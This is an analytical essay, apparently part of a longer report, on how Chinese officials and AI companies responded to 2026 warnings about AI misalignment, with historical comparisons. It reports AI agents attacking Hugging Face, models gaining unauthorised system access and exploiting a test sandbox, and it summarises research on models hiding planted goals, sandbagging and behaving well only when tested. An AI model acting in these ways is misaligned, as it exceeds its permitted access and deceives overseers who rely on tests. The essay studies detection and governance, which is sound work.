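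The evidence from the incident probably mattered most to people inside the companies, who could compare it with what they had seen in their own models. Amodei named the incident as one of two things that had changed his mind, and his argument depends on details in METR's report, published 17 days earlier. He had signed the July letter before the report came out, so at most the report moved him from wanting the tools for a slowdown to wanting the slowdown itself. Altman experienced the incident directly and called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Musk and Hassabis gave no sign in their short replies of how much either report had influenced them.

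## How China received American AI warnings in 2026

Amodei's plan for slowing AI needed the cooperation of China, home to the American companies' closest foreign competitors. But his essay of 12 September also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Most public replies from Chinese readers dealt with the essay's warning about China rather than its warning about AI.

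### What Chinese officials said

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), which describes the question he was answering as one about Amodei's essay. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives a narrower version, in which he was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. If that version is right, Guo was rejecting an accusation against China. He did not say whether a group of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, as Amodei feared.

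Other officials treated AI as dangerous. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage "AI security risks". The Chinese word for security also means safety, so he could have meant spies and hackers or misaligned models. According to the Chinese account of their September meeting, President Xi Jinping told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

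The clearest official sign of concern is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published that month. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes its warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", which might exceed human control. This resembles one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Thorbecke thinks Beijing was addressing Western readers, since it also released the document in English. A government that wanted to look responsible abroad might write the same warning without being worried, so the warning is weaker evidence of concern than a rule that made Chinese companies delay a model would be. Thorbecke adds that China already regulates AI heavily.

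### State media and the charge of market dominance

Asia Times reported that when news of planned US–China talks on AI broke in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. They read Amodei's essay the same way. A Global Times editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Five days later the newspaper's reporters argued that the American calls for a slowdown were a way of "maintaining market dominance". If a company truly believed that AI should slow down, they wrote, "its behavior would match". They pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after those plans became known. Anthropic had not paused its own work, and it had committed to buying computing power, including $35 billion from one supplier, $45 billion from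 another and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years.

This amounts to a fair demand for a costly signal, and Anthropic's best answer was still its promise to admit outside evaluators. But some of the evidence for the charge is weaker than it looks. A company needs computing power to serve customers as well as to train models, and Amodei had not proposed to halt training. The share sale may even count against the charge. An Associated Press headline alongside Castillo and Chan's story said that AI stocks had plunged after the calls to slow down, and a company about to list its shares would not want that. The charge also fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had paused some of its training by August.

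Global Times accepted American companies' evidence that AI was dangerous but doubted their motives. Its article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) listed recent American disclosures without disputing them, including Anthropic's report of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

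By early October another state outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, which is linked to the state broadcaster, had published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that judged cooperation more likely than it had been a few months earlier. Trump and Xi had just agreed to regular talks on AI, which is a likelier reason for this optimism than new evidence about the technology. State media are probably a better guide to Beijing's diplomacy than to what Chinese engineers believe.

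### Chinese companies and their agents

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. In remarks Thorbecke cites from Reuters, he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". She notes that he also acknowledged the need for balance. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would gain if Chinese developers sped up.

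Xu resembles the rival who believes a warning but thinks it applies to someone else. If he is right, Chinese companies would have to build the dangerous models before they could see the danger for themselves, which is a problem for anyone who expects evidence to persuade them.

They may be closer to that point than he implied. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, cites scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means the American model would win about 55% of the time. But people there mostly judge single answers, and a model that is nearly as good at those can still be well behind at working in a group of agents for days, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

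Some Chinese agents have already misbehaved. Thorbecke reports that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment used for a cybersecurity test. This resembles the early stage of the OpenAI incident, before the agents attacked anyone. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, also co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Liang had less to gain from saying this than Xu had from urging speed, since DeepSeek builds such systems. But calling agents untrustworthy does not commit him to building them more slowly.

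### Chinese researchers

Global Times chose which researchers to quote, and most of them study policy or the technology industry. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, accused the leading American companies of turning "short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford audits and safety tests, while later entrants would struggle to. His point holds whatever the companies' motives are, and it applies to small American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

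Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, wanted common rules and thought a winner-takes-all race would make them harder to agree on. In May, after Trump visited Beijing, a centre at Fudan (2026) had called the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI promising.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thorbecke cites, argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If she is right, Chinese companies may face the danger sooner than Xu expects, and Western observers may not notice.

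### Why Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead

Chinese officials had particular reason to distrust Anthropic. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, the company published *2028*, an essay arguing that democracies must lead in AI.

Anthropic's reasons were mostly about power. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. The most capable models would also bring military advantages. Anthropic cited its Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

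Anthropic also made a safety argument. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic thought Chinese companies were already less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. In tests by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that criminals could misuse the DeepSeek model, but poor evidence about whether Chinese agents are more likely than American ones to pursue goals of their own.

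Anthropic asked the US government to stop chip smuggling and to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. It also wanted action against distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. It hoped these measures would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supported safety talks with Chinese experts, but thought they would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

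A request from Anthropic to Beijing is very weak evidence of danger. The company had asked Washington to hold back Chinese AI two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and would presumably have kept asking without the attack. Suppose Chinese officials see a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a 90% chance that Anthropic wants China to slow down, whether or not the danger is real. Hearing the request leaves their estimate of the danger at 10%. Stalin was similarly suspicious of the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

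Amodei's call for American companies to slow down should have been more convincing. He wanted the United States far ahead, which gave him a strong reason not to give up any of its progress, so his proposal suggests that he was really worried. But he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep going, the Americans can lose almost six months before China catches up. If chip controls stretched the lead to 18 months, they could slow down by another year.

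Anthropic can therefore sincerely regard the controls as a way to make a slowdown possible, while a Chinese official sees a plan in which China goes more slowly and the United States stays first. Even an equal slowdown would leave China second. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Castillo and Chan, said the obvious question for Beijing was what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to the best computing power. China had joined the Montreal Protocol after other countries offered it money and extra time, whereas Amodei was asking it to cooperate while the chip controls stayed in place.

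### Whether Washington listened

President Trump did not accept the warning either. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chen, citing Reuters, writes that Trump spoke of putting guardrails in place but dismissed AI's critics as "very negative forces" describing things that would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety, and that losing America's edge would threaten national security.

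Trump's position had changed little by November, when he met Xi at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes their opposing positions. The White House accord of September had set no limit on how fast companies could develop AI.

The US government was quicker to act against China. In early September the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).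 Anthropic had asked for this in May, although the department may have had other reasons. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, its spokesperson Mao Ning answered that nobody should divide AI by ideology or form exclusive blocs, according to Zeng's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

An official in Beijing could reasonably ask why China should act on a warning that the American president had dismissed. Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen American restraint over the hydrogen bomb as a trick or a weakness, but in 2026 the US government had not offered any restraint on AI.

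### What the two governments agreed

The American and Chinese governments kept talking. Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the existing trade negotiations. Using the trade negotiations gave the dialogue senior negotiators, but it also meant that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. Huxiu adds that the American trade representative had ruled out discussing chip controls.

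After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, although the White House promised another exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". A few days later, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

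Huxiu links the channel to a mistake by the American military that CNN had reported on 18 September. That spring, an analyst using an AI chatbot had produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst realised the report was wrong and the military called off a planned boarding. The story may have made a channel seem more urgent, but it can't explain the dialogue, because the two leaders had agreed on that in May. The danger also came from people trusting a false report, which didn't require the chatbot to have aims of its own.

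The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting, he instead reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. He also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

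| Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments agreed; they held one round in September and planned another for November |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Both agreed to create one, without publishing how it would work |
| Humans in major military decisions | Trump and Xi agreed, according to Bessent |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it; China's public summary did not list it |
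| Shared definition of a serious risk | Chinese commentators proposed it |
| Slower AI development | Neither government committed itself |

It is unclear whether the November round took place separately from the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. In that article, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

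### Reporting a dangerous finding

By mid-November there was still no public sign that the incident channel was working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wanted them to settle those questions and set a deadline for reporting and a consequence for failing to report. According to Huxiu, the governments also disagreed about who should decide whether a threat was serious.

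The channel connects governments, so an American company that found its newest model misaligned would have to tell the US government and hope that officials passed the finding on. They might not if the company had found the problem in a test and it had harmed nobody. But other reactor operators badly needed to know about the valve failure at Davis-Besse, even though it also had no serious consequences.

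Thorbecke objects that such a channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the other side may not answer. When the Pentagon called Beijing on a crisis line about a Chinese balloon in 2023, Beijing declined the call. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

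Even a working alert might be misunderstood. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, points out that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there would have to judge whether its developer had lost control of it or the US government had sent it.

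## Which conditions mattered, and which of them AI misalignment findings meet

A Chinese official who received an alert like that would have to decide whether to believe it and judge what China would lose by acting on it. Joliot in 1939 and ICI's managers in 1986 faced much the same decision. The table compares eight earlier cases and the two from 2026 on seven conditions that might make a rival more likely to act.

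| Rival | Could check the evidence | Sender bore a cost first | Danger fell on rival too | Affordable remedy | Compliance visible | Experts had a channel | Third party had leverage | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joliot's laboratory, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Published |
| American fission laboratories, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Withheld papers |
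| Soviet Union, weapon locks, 1960s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Fitted locks, perhaps for its own reasons |
| DNA laboratories, 1974 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Apparently waited |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons, after 1969 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Expanded its programme in secret |
| CFC producers, 1986–1987 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Resisted until governments acted |
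| Governments, CFCs, 1987–1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Joined the treaty |
| American reactor operators, after 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted inspections |
| American AI companies, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Agreed in public, with no clear slowdown |
| Chinese AI developers, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No known slowdown |

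Bohr's appeal and the hydrogen bomb report are missing because neither reached Moscow as a warning. Davis-Besse and Leningrad are missing because the operators who needed those warnings never received them. Without a channel for the warning, the other conditions could not affect the outcome.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Rivals held back in five of the eight earlier cases. All five had a remedy that rivals could adopt without a large sacrifice, and none of the other three fully met that condition. Whether rivals shared the danger also nearly separates the two groups, but Joliot is an exception. He lived much nearer to Germany than Szilard did, and still published because he thought a bomb was many years away.

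The quality of the evidence does not distinguish the rivals that acted on a warning from those that did not. Joliot had made the key measurement himself, and the European CFC producers could repeat much of DuPont's calculation, yet neither held back. The biologists waited despite having almost no data. Evidence probably matters most to a rival that can act on it without giving up too much.

Visible compliance also made no consistent difference, because how much it matters depends on the remedy. For example, the ban on biological weapons badly needed inspection, but Soviet weapon locks worked without it.

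Leverage helped most where the remedy was too expensive for a rival to adopt on its own. India and China joined the Montreal Protocol after other countries had offered money and limited trade with non-members, both of which changed the cost of joining. A third party can therefore make a remedy affordable for a rival.

These ratings depend on hindsight. Anyone who knows that a rival complied will be inclined to say the remedy required little sacrifice. Szilard's plan would have protected each laboratory's claim to a discovery, and if Joliot had accepted it, historians might now say the same of that plan. Changing the plan's rating on this condition from "partly" to "yes" would leave no condition that separates the two groups.

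Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and there are only eight finished cases. Historians tend to write about warnings that turned out to matter, so a list like this probably omits many that a competitor quietly heeded or rightly ignored. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports similar worries in them. Toby Ord, one of the writers reviewed, points out that history doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what a warning lacks than for predicting whether rivals will act on it.

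### Incidents, tests and readings

How well competitors can check a misalignment finding depends on how the company discovered it. Incidents with outside victims are the easiest to believe. Hugging Face itself reported the break-in, so competitors did not have to rely on OpenAI's word that something had happened.

Explaining an incident is harder, because the company that caused it holds most of the evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for AI companies to log all such events and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind them. Investigators would still get evidence only after a model had misbehaved and perhaps hurt someone.

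A behavioural test can come earlier. If one company publishes the questions and the scoring, a competitor can privately run the test on its own models without revealing anything. But a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A pass may therefore show a competitor only how its model behaves when the model suspects a test.

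A reading of the model's internals is meant to get round this problem, but it is the hardest finding for anyone else to check.

### Searching for goals that researchers planted

Nobody can look up an ordinary model's true goals, so researchers test their methods on models with a planted goal or habit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early blind exercise in which three of four human teams found a planted objective, and introduces a much larger test.

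Researchers trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each examination, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

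The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another AI write the openings of many texts and collected the model's continuations. On the easiest group of models, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. One tool, intended to push models towards honesty, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

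The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. Human investigators have struggled too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models. Two hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly on some tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours on the models, but caught only one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

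A measure based on the models' internals had correctly flagged one of the hiding models, but it also gave false alarms, and the team found it hard to trust. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. The contest was harder than most real cases would be, because one team was trying to fool the other, and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate. But competitors would soon stop listening to a company that accused honest models this often.

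Other planted goals may be too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, some methods made the quirk much easier for their tools to read than others did. The quirk was often harder to read when they mixed it into the model's normal training, as might happen by accident, than when they added it afterwards. The same tools may therefore be worse at finding a real goal than their success with planted ones suggests.

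*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools add anything to questioning the model. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false one. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models were truthful, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they were silent or misleading, tools that traced how strongly each piece of information affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several well-known alternatives gave no reliable benefit.

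Anthropic's method produces a more readable result. One altered copy of the model turns the model's internal numbers into text, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from that text. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. In a test with a hidden motive planted in an older Claude model, investigators using this method found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The text can be wrong, and sometimes describes things that were never in the conversation.

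### What a competitor would need

To repeat a reading of another company's model, a competitor would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model and build on it, so a company that shared them would be handing over its product.

The competitor would also have to train its own version of the tool, because Anthropic's method uses copies of the model under study. Anthropic has published the code and finished versions for several open models, which makes this easier, but the training is still expensive.

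Even with the tool, the competitor would need a reason to trust it. The company giving the warning could offer a blind trial, in which a neutral evaluator would plant goals in some copies of a model, leave others unchanged, and measure how often the company's researchers could tell them apart. The trial would show how often the researchers wrongly flag unchanged copies, which a single alarming result cannot show. Nobody would have to give model weights to a competitor.

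A competitor probably cares more about its own models than about the model in the warning. A finding is more likely to apply to its models if the misaligned goal came from a common training practice, such as rewarding high scores however the model obtains them. If the goal came from a mistake in one company's data, other companies' models may not be affected. Szablewski and colleagues found that patterns in how readable a quirk was often did not carry over from one model design to another, so a competitor that failed to find the same internal pattern in its own models could not rule out the same goal.

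They also trained new models on the answers of models with quirks. The new models learned the quirks, which were usually much harder to read in them than in the original models. The researchers chose answers that would pass the quirks on, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. Still, if a laboratory has trained its model on a competitor's answers, the result is a reason for it to take a warning about the competitor's model seriously.

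A warning is most useful when it explains how a model's misaligned goal arose, but that explanation may also reveal how the company trains its best models. The warning can also reveal the model's capabilities, which may encourage a competitor to build something similar. Publishing exactly what a detector measures could help someone train a model to pass it.

### The other conditions for AI companies

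A company that discloses a hidden goal in an unreleased model puts itself at a disadvantage that it could usually have avoided by keeping quiet. It can add to that disadvantage by stopping work on the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed training runs.

An affordable remedy is harder to find. DuPont hoped to replace CFCs with more profitable chemicals, but a company that stops improving its models has no obvious substitute to sell, though it can keep selling its existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish most of the results and code from that research.

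Auditors could check how companies divided their computing power, but would find it much harder to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company would have less reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work, though, if its competitors could read the results. Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, which is much stricter than Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days.

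Hardware may also be easier to inspect than software. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

The American government has leverage over American companies, but so far it has used it to require audits, not to limit how fast they develop AI. Its leverage over Chinese laboratories comes from chip controls, which apply whatever a laboratory does about safety and so give it no reason to slow down. By contrast, a country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade limits by joining the treaty.

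### How information about risk changes a race

A warning cannot influence a rival that cares only about staying ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Under this formula, a country that pauses while the other continues always becomes less secure. The formula omits the harm from misalignment because the paper treats defeat by a rival as immediate and misalignment as a problem for later. That assumption is wrong if misalignment could cause a disaster within a year or two.

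Even a rival that fears disaster may respond unexpectedly. In the basic model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops is no longer exposed to the danger, so a higher risk always shortens the race. In another version, the company stops developing but remains exposed to the risk from the technology it already has. How much risk the next step adds then matters more than the current level of risk.

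Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company earns 100 a year from its current model and would earn 120 from the next. It discounts future earnings by 5% a year. The current model carries a 5% annual risk of a disaster that would end all earnings, and the next model an 8% risk. Stopping at the current model is worth 100 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 1,000, and continuing to the next is worth 120 / (0.05 + 0.08), or about 923, so the company stops.

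Suppose a warning persuades the company that both models are ten percentage points riskier. Stopping is then worth 100 / 0.20 = 500 and continuing is worth 120 / 0.23, or about 522, so the company continues. The next model's extra risk matters less to the company because it has less of a future to protect. A warning that only the next model is more dangerous would instead favor stopping. The perverse result also disappears if the company can withdraw the risky model, which is a good reason for a warning to explain how.

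*Racing to Ruin* also suggests that a company that stops first might encourage its rivals to race for longer, if the company's work had been adding to the danger those rivals faced. This conjecture conflicts with the assurance game, in which one company's pause makes it more worthwhile for another to pause.

Information about who is ahead can do harm as well. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams can give up safety to improve their chance of winning. Armstrong's group compared teams that knew nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's, and concluded that more knowledge made disaster more likely. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has a strong reason to give up safety. A detailed warning may therefore do some harm if it also shows competitors how advanced the sender's model is.

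*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people raced for at least five rounds. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but they raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. A company that falls behind by pausing alone may therefore be tempted to take more risks when it resumes.

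*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three obstacles to slowing down: companies value the future less than the present, others bear part of the danger these companies create, and a competitor may win the prize. A convincing warning can make the danger look larger, but it removes none of these obstacles.

### A hypothetical warning

Suppose an American company has an unreleased model that passes every behavioural test. Its researchers then find signs in the model's internals that it behaves well only while people check its work, and that it intends to pass its own aims on to the next model it helps build. The company stops using the model, delays its launch and tells an American competitor and a Chinese laboratory.

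The AI Futures Project recommends withdrawing a model in this situation until good safeguards are in place. It also suggests giving someone the authority in advance to do this, so that the company doesn't have to argue about it during the emergency.

The American competitor can see that the launch is late, but not why. It could ask to send a neutral evaluator to the company's offices to examine the evidence, much as METR examined transcripts at OpenAI. It can also search its own models, since it already has their weights.

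Suppose the competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that its own model has a similar goal. If the model does, the competitor's search would find it 35% of the time, about the rate Sheshadri and colleagues measured for ordinary conversation. If it doesn't, assume the search would still give a false alarm 10% of the time, a figure invented for this example. Finding something would raise the probability to 78%, while finding nothing would lower it only to 42%. A clean result is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the warning, but managers who want to continue will probably use it to do so.

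The competitor could immediately stop using its newest model for AI research and watch its agents more closely. Neither step requires an agreement. But if it insisted that the first company promise to pause training too before it would pause its own, it would face the antitrust problem that Amodei wanted the government to solve.

The Chinese laboratory has less evidence for judging the warning. The American company is very unlikely to let the laboratory's staff inspect the model, and it may worry that explaining the finding in detail would improve Chinese AI. The laboratory might also suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down, particularly if the American company had lobbied for chip controls.

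But the American company could offer evidence about the laboratory's own models if the laboratory publishes their weights, as Alibaba does with some of its Qwen models. Sheshadri and colleagues used one of these to make additional models for their tests. The American company could search the published model for the same kind of goal and send its method and results to the laboratory, which could repeat the work without anyone else's weights. A positive result would be much harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

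The Chinese laboratory could then search its unreleased models, tell its government or delay a release. Pausing would be a much bigger decision, because the laboratory could not tell whether the American company had really stopped. Most likely, both recipients would search their models and neither would stop training. The searches would still have some value. The earlier rival that expected to lose 14 would give up 5 for a search if the search could prevent more than about a third of its expected loss.

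### Safety topics that rival states could share

Like the incident reporting that RAND recommends, a simple behavioural test suits cooperation between rival states, because each side can use it alone. Hatz cites a proposal by Ortega that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would help the planned US-China channel, because officials would not have to decide during a crisis whether an embarrassing event was serious enough to mention.

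The two countries could also discuss criminal misuse of models that are already widely available. Both would benefit, and neither would have to reveal its best work. These talks would not solve misalignment, but the experts would get to know each other before they had something more urgent to discuss.

Methods for reading a model's internals look more like the complex locks in Ding's theory, since researchers need practice to use them well. But researchers in both countries can practise on open models, without access to each other's best systems. They can also try to break each other's methods. The United States chose its current encryption standard through an open competition in which entrants tried to break each other's designs, and a Belgian design won in 2000. People don't need to trust a method's inventors as much if outsiders have tried to break it and failed.

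Sharing safety methods would not make other American proposals acceptable to China. Hatz notes that Boudreaux and colleagues take the Soviet rejection of the plan for international control of atomic energy as a warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### Whether AI is too different

Hatz lists the reasons some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and progress is unusually fast. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb's danger.

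Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can provide concepts for thinking about competition, show which policies are likely to fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A difference can also be informative if it explains why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI.

This is a good reason to study the cases but a weaker one to make predictions from them, because if both similarities and differences count as lessons, hardly anything could show that the comparison was bad. Looking beyond nuclear weapons answers some of these objections better. Private companies made CFCs and ran most American reactors. Recombinant DNA had uses in many fields, and the scientists who paused their experiments disagreed about the danger.

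The objection about speed is harder to answer. About 14 years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, while Amodei thought AI companies might have 6 to 12 months. A misaligned model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, a problem that did not arise in any of the earlier cases. Chlorine's reaction with ozone, for example, did not depend on whether anyone was measuring it.
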